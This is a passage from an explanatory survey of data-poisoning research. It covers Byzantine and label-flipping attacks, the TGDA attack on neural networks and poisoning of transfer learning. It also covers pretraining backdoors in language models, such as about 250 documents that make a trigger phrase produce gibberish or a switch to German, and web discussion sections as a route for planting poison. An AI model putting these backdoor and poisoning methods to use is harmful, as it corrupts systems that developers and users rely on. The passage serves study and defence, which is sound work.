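The equivalence concerns which models an attacker can reach, but the two attacks can still differ in how well the trained model handles new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied how much the loss can change when one honest training example changes. The smaller this change, the closer the loss on new data stays to the training loss. For convex losses and a particular robust rule, poisoned data on f of n workers increase this change by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can increase it by at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). With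 40 bad workers out of 100, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants.

The difference arises because Byzantine workers can watch the messages and adapt if one honest example changes, whereas a poisoner has already committed to a dataset. Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, so the difference is unproven for the small shares that seem most realistic.

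### Choosing new poison in every round

A data poisoner who can see the current model and send new points in every round more closely resembles a Byzantine worker. Bouaziz and colleagues compute a malicious gradient, then search for images that produce a similar one. An exact match may not exist, because a small colour photograph has only 3,072 adjustable values and a neural network has far more parameters.

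This attack's success depended heavily on the training method. With 1% poison and ordinary stochastic gradient descent, three of four training runs diverged when the images imitated Baruch and colleagues' small shifts. Images that imitated a reversed gradient slowed training only slightly. Against Adam, a common training method that rescales gradients, none of the attacks prevented learning. With 20% poison, imitating a reversed gradient lowered the best accuracy from 67% to 61% and delayed it from the 4th pass over the data to the 34th.

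In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a more restricted attacker, who sees the model in every round but can only flip the labels of some existing examples. For two-class logistic regression, flipping the label y of an example x changes its gradient by exactly yx, whatever the model currently predicts. The attacker therefore computes the inner product of yx with the honest gradient for every example within reach and flips those where it is most negative. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this type of selection is best for a single round when the server averages, but not that it does the most damage over a whole training run.

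Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. With the same number of flips, an attacker with access to more of the data could do more harm, probably because they had more examples to choose from. The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, and was nearly as effective against them as Baruch and colleagues' attack.

For a convex learner, the damage from such flips can be bounded. If no input is longer than R, flipping a share ρ of the labels changes the average gradient by at most ρR. If the honest loss also curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, gradient descent with small steps ends up within ρR/μ of the honest minimum. With 5% flips, R = 1 and μ = 0.1, that distance is 0.5. The attacker can keep the model moving inside this region indefinitely but can't make it diverge, whereas a Byzantine worker under plain averaging has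 no such limit.

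## Untargeted poisoning of neural networks and language models

Most guarantees for convex learners depend on training always reaching the model with the lowest loss on the mixed data. A neural network's loss is non-convex because its inputs pass through several layers of weights, so training can end at many different models.

### What changes without convexity

Adding a second layer to the earlier small regression is enough to cause problems. Suppose the model predicts abx instead of wx, so its slope is the product of two weights. On the clean data, its average loss exceeds the minimum by (ab − 1)².

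- *The minimum is no longer unique.* Any weights with ab = 1 are optimal, such as (1, 1) or (2, 0.5), and the starting point determines which ones training reaches. These all make the same predictions, but a large network can have minima that fit the training data equally well and disagree on new inputs. An attacker who tests poison on a copy of the network can't be sure where the victim's training will end.
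- *A poisoned point's effect is harder to predict.* The loss is flat along the curve ab = 1, so the Hessian has no inverse there. The formula that gradient attacks use to calculate how a poisoned point moves the parameters therefore breaks down.
- *A zero gradient proves less.* The convex version needed 112 poisoned points to bring the slope to zero. Here, the gradient at a = b = 0 is zero whatever the data, so the target meets the gradient condition without any poison. But the loss falls if both weights grow together, so training from almost any other starting point moves away from this target.

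Several certificates also fail for neural networks, including the minimax limit on damage, though partition voting still works. Suya and colleagues' lower bound assumes that training never produces the target model if another model has a lower training loss. A network's training can stop at the target even when such a model exists, so an attacker might need fewer poisoning points than the bound.

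### The TGDA attack

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a leader-follower model from economics. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training on it. This is the same two-level problem as before, but Lu, Kamath and Yu solve it without training the victim to convergence after every change to the poison.

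Their attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), uses a second neural network to generate the poison. This generator takes clean training images with their labels and alters the images, but the labels stay the same. The attack then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The attacker adjusts the generator once to raise the victim's loss on clean validation data.
2. The victim takes 20 ordinary gradient steps on the clean and poisoned data together.

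The attacker updates the generator with the "total" gradient, which includes the poison's effect on the victim's weights. This is the earlier formula with the inverse Hessian, but it is only approximate here because the victim is still training. The running time does not grow with the poisoning budget, because the attacker updates the generator instead of each image separately.

Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with older attacks on all ten MNIST digits, with a 3% budget. After each attack, they trained a model from scratch. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. A negative number means accuracy rose.

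| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Attack time, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 hours |
| Minimax | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 hours |
| Minimax with target models | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 hours |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 hours |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 hours |

The older attacks hardly affected the networks. The back-gradient attack, which had worked on small subsets of the data, took three months of computation to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points.

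TGDA did more damage on CIFAR-10, where it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points. The attack took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

These losses look small partly because the networks were very accurate to begin with. Both error rates more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98% for the convolutional network and from 5.05% to 10.59% for the ResNet. But Suya and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it raises the error rate by more than the poisoning ratio. By that standard, TGDA succeeded on CIFAR-10 and failed on MNIST.

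### Robust networks or weak attacks?

Weak attacks seem to explain much of this. In Lu and colleagues' tests, poison built against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, while poison built against logistic regression lowered it by only 2.79. The search had therefore missed a better attack even on a convex learner. A year later, Gradient Canceling did more than five times as much damage to the same convolutional network with the same amount of poisoned data, even when the poisoned images were restricted to valid pixel values.

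There is also some evidence that networks are harder to poison. When restricted to valid pixel values, Gradient Canceling did almost twice as much damage to logistic regression as to the convolutional network. Networks also resist wrong labels. When Lu and colleagues added one example with a flipped label for every clean one, neither MNIST network lost more than 0.1 points. One possible reason is that a flexible network can fit individual mislabelled images without changing its predictions for most others. This flexibility gives little protection against poison designed to change those predictions.

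With the budget fixed at 3%, two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 became less effective as the training set grew. Results from 100 or 1,000 training images may therefore exaggerate the danger to a model trained on the full dataset.

Researchers can sometimes compare an attack on a convex learner with a proven upper bound on the damage, but they can usually compare an attack on an ordinary deep network only with other attacks. Each stronger attack has shown that tests with the previous one underestimated the danger. Without a useful upper bound, nobody can say how much of the apparent robustness is real.

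### A linear classifier on pretrained features

Training only a linear classifier on features from a frozen, pretrained network keeps the loss convex. The threshold for a target model and the minimax bound therefore apply, with features in place of raw inputs.

However, the attacker usually has to supply images and can't set the features directly. The feasible set therefore contains only features that the frozen network can produce from a valid image, and it has no simple shape. A defender can still get a valid bound by allowing every feature vector within some range, but the bound may be loose because many of those vectors can't come from any valid image.

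The earlier results for CIFAR-10 classifiers used a network pretrained on the same photographs. Lu and colleagues also tested transfer learning, using a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier lost with a 3% budget. "Feature matching" is their attack, described earlier, that starts from harmful features.

| Attack | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
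|---|---|---|
| Attacker sets the features directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Gradient Canceling, unrestricted images | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient Canceling, restricted images | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Feature matching, stronger similarity penalty | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, weaker similarity penalty | 12.4 | 33.5 |

Every attack did more damage in transfer learning. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the new task's images differ from those the network was first trained on.

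But the largest transfer-learning figures for feature matching depend on a small number of images with abnormally large pixel values. With the stronger penalty, 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images had such values, and removing them reduced the accuracy loss from 21.5 points to 7.2. With the weaker penalty, removing 274 images reduced it from 33.5 points to 6.7. A simple range check on pixel values therefore removed most of the damage. In a repeat of the test with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the attack lowered accuracy by 6.3 points after the same check.

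More poison does little extra damage if the attacker can't find suitable images. With restricted Gradient Canceling, raising the budget from 3% to 10% increased the damage only from 2.5 to 2.7 points for the first network and from 4.4 to 5.6 for the second. Even "unlearnable examples", which alter every training image, lowered accuracy by less than 8 points when the feature network was frozen, compared with about 75 when the whole network was trained from scratch.

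These experiments assume that the attacker knows the frozen network's weights and that nobody has tampered with them. If the victim then trains the whole network, the problem is no longer convex.

### A denial-of-service backdoor in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish on command. When published in October 2025, these experiments by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute were the largest on poisoning a language model's pretraining, the stage at which it learns from a huge collection of text.

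They called this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor, not untargeted poisoning in the strict sense, because the model produces gibberish only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase and otherwise writes normally.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran each combination three times, which gave 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random text.

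To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

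Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The newer result therefore makes the attack look much more practical.

Souly and colleagues also tested another backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share of the data. One of these backdoored models scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks. When they fine-tuned existing chat models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

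It is less clear whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that denial-of-service backdoors did survive in models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies whether poisoned pretraining data can make an AI agent take a harmful action, cites both studies as evidence of survival, but Souly and colleagues report that their own pretraining attacks did not persist through later training. Further pretraining on clean data also slowly weakened their German backdoor.

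### Why a fixed number can be enough

For convex learners, the amount of poison needed to lower general accuracy grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. This is consistent with 250 documents being enough for a backdoor, because clean data does little to counteract a backdoor.

The small regression can show both patterns. Add a second feature, z, which is 0 in every clean example and acts as the trigger. The model now predicts wx + vz. If the attacker adds one point with x = 0, z = 1 and y = −3, training sets v to −3 and leaves the slope w at 1. Predictions for ordinary inputs don't change, but the trigger lowers any prediction by 3. One point is enough whether there are 1,000 clean points or a million, because v has no effect on how well the model fits the clean points.

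Suppose the attacker instead wants to bring the slope w to zero, and x and y must again lie between −3 and 3. Every clean point now counteracts the poisoned ones. The attacker needs 112 poisoned points if there are 1,000 clean points, and 111,112 if there are a million clean points with the same averages. Untargeted poisoning of this learner therefore takes a fixed proportion of poisoned points, whereas the backdoor takes a fixed number.

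Language models share parameters between tasks, so the separation is not as clean as in this example. Clean data could dilute the backdoor somewhat, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest may help offset the dilution. They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training batch, so the number of updates containing poison may matter as well as the number of examples. They tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poisoned documents.

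### General damage to language models

Random text does surprisingly little general damage to a language model. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that 5% random noise in the pretraining data raised the loss by only 0.2%. For a model with a loss of 3, that would raise perplexity by about 0.6%. Training did not collapse even with 20% noise.

A more detailed study comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing different shares of poison, either random text or unexpected switches to French. The poisoned documents contained a trigger, but the researchers measured perplexity on clean text without it, so their results concern general damage. They found that the relative increase in perplexity approximately follows

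C · pᵃ,

where p is the poisoned share of the tokens. The constants C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The exponent a is generally not a whole number, which is unexpected.

For a smooth learner with a well-defined minimum, the exponent a should be 2. A small share p of poison moves the parameters in proportion to p. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that movement. In the small regression, one poisoned point at x = 3, y = −3 raises the clean loss by 0.00032, and two raise it by 0.00125, about four times as much.

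Halder and colleagues think the difference arises because a language model's loss is nearly flat in many directions, and longer training gives the poison more time to move the parameters along them. They found many such directions in a 168-million-parameter model but present the link to the measured exponents as a hypothesis.

They also show that a convex learner can have an exponent other than 2. They use a linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, and the learner limits how much any example can count. Lowering the limit reduces the poison's influence but wastes information. In one case they solved, the damage under the best limit is proportional to p when there is plenty of data for every parameter, but to √p when data are scarce. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore reduces the damage to a hundredth when data are plentiful, but only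 to a tenth when they are scarce. With scarce data, a single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones that affect the same parameter.

Neither study optimised the poison to do as much general damage as possible. Their results show what crude poison does to language models, and an optimised attack might do more damage.

An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public discussion sections on web pages are a feasible route. It also introduces a way to estimate how much of the added text would survive web crawling and developers' subsequent filtering. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That 0.27% is more than a thousand times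 the share that backdoored the 13-billion-parameter model, but far less than the 5% of random noise that barely affected general performance.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. The noise experiments suggest that publishing random text would be a poor way to do this, because the activists would have to supply a large share of that data.
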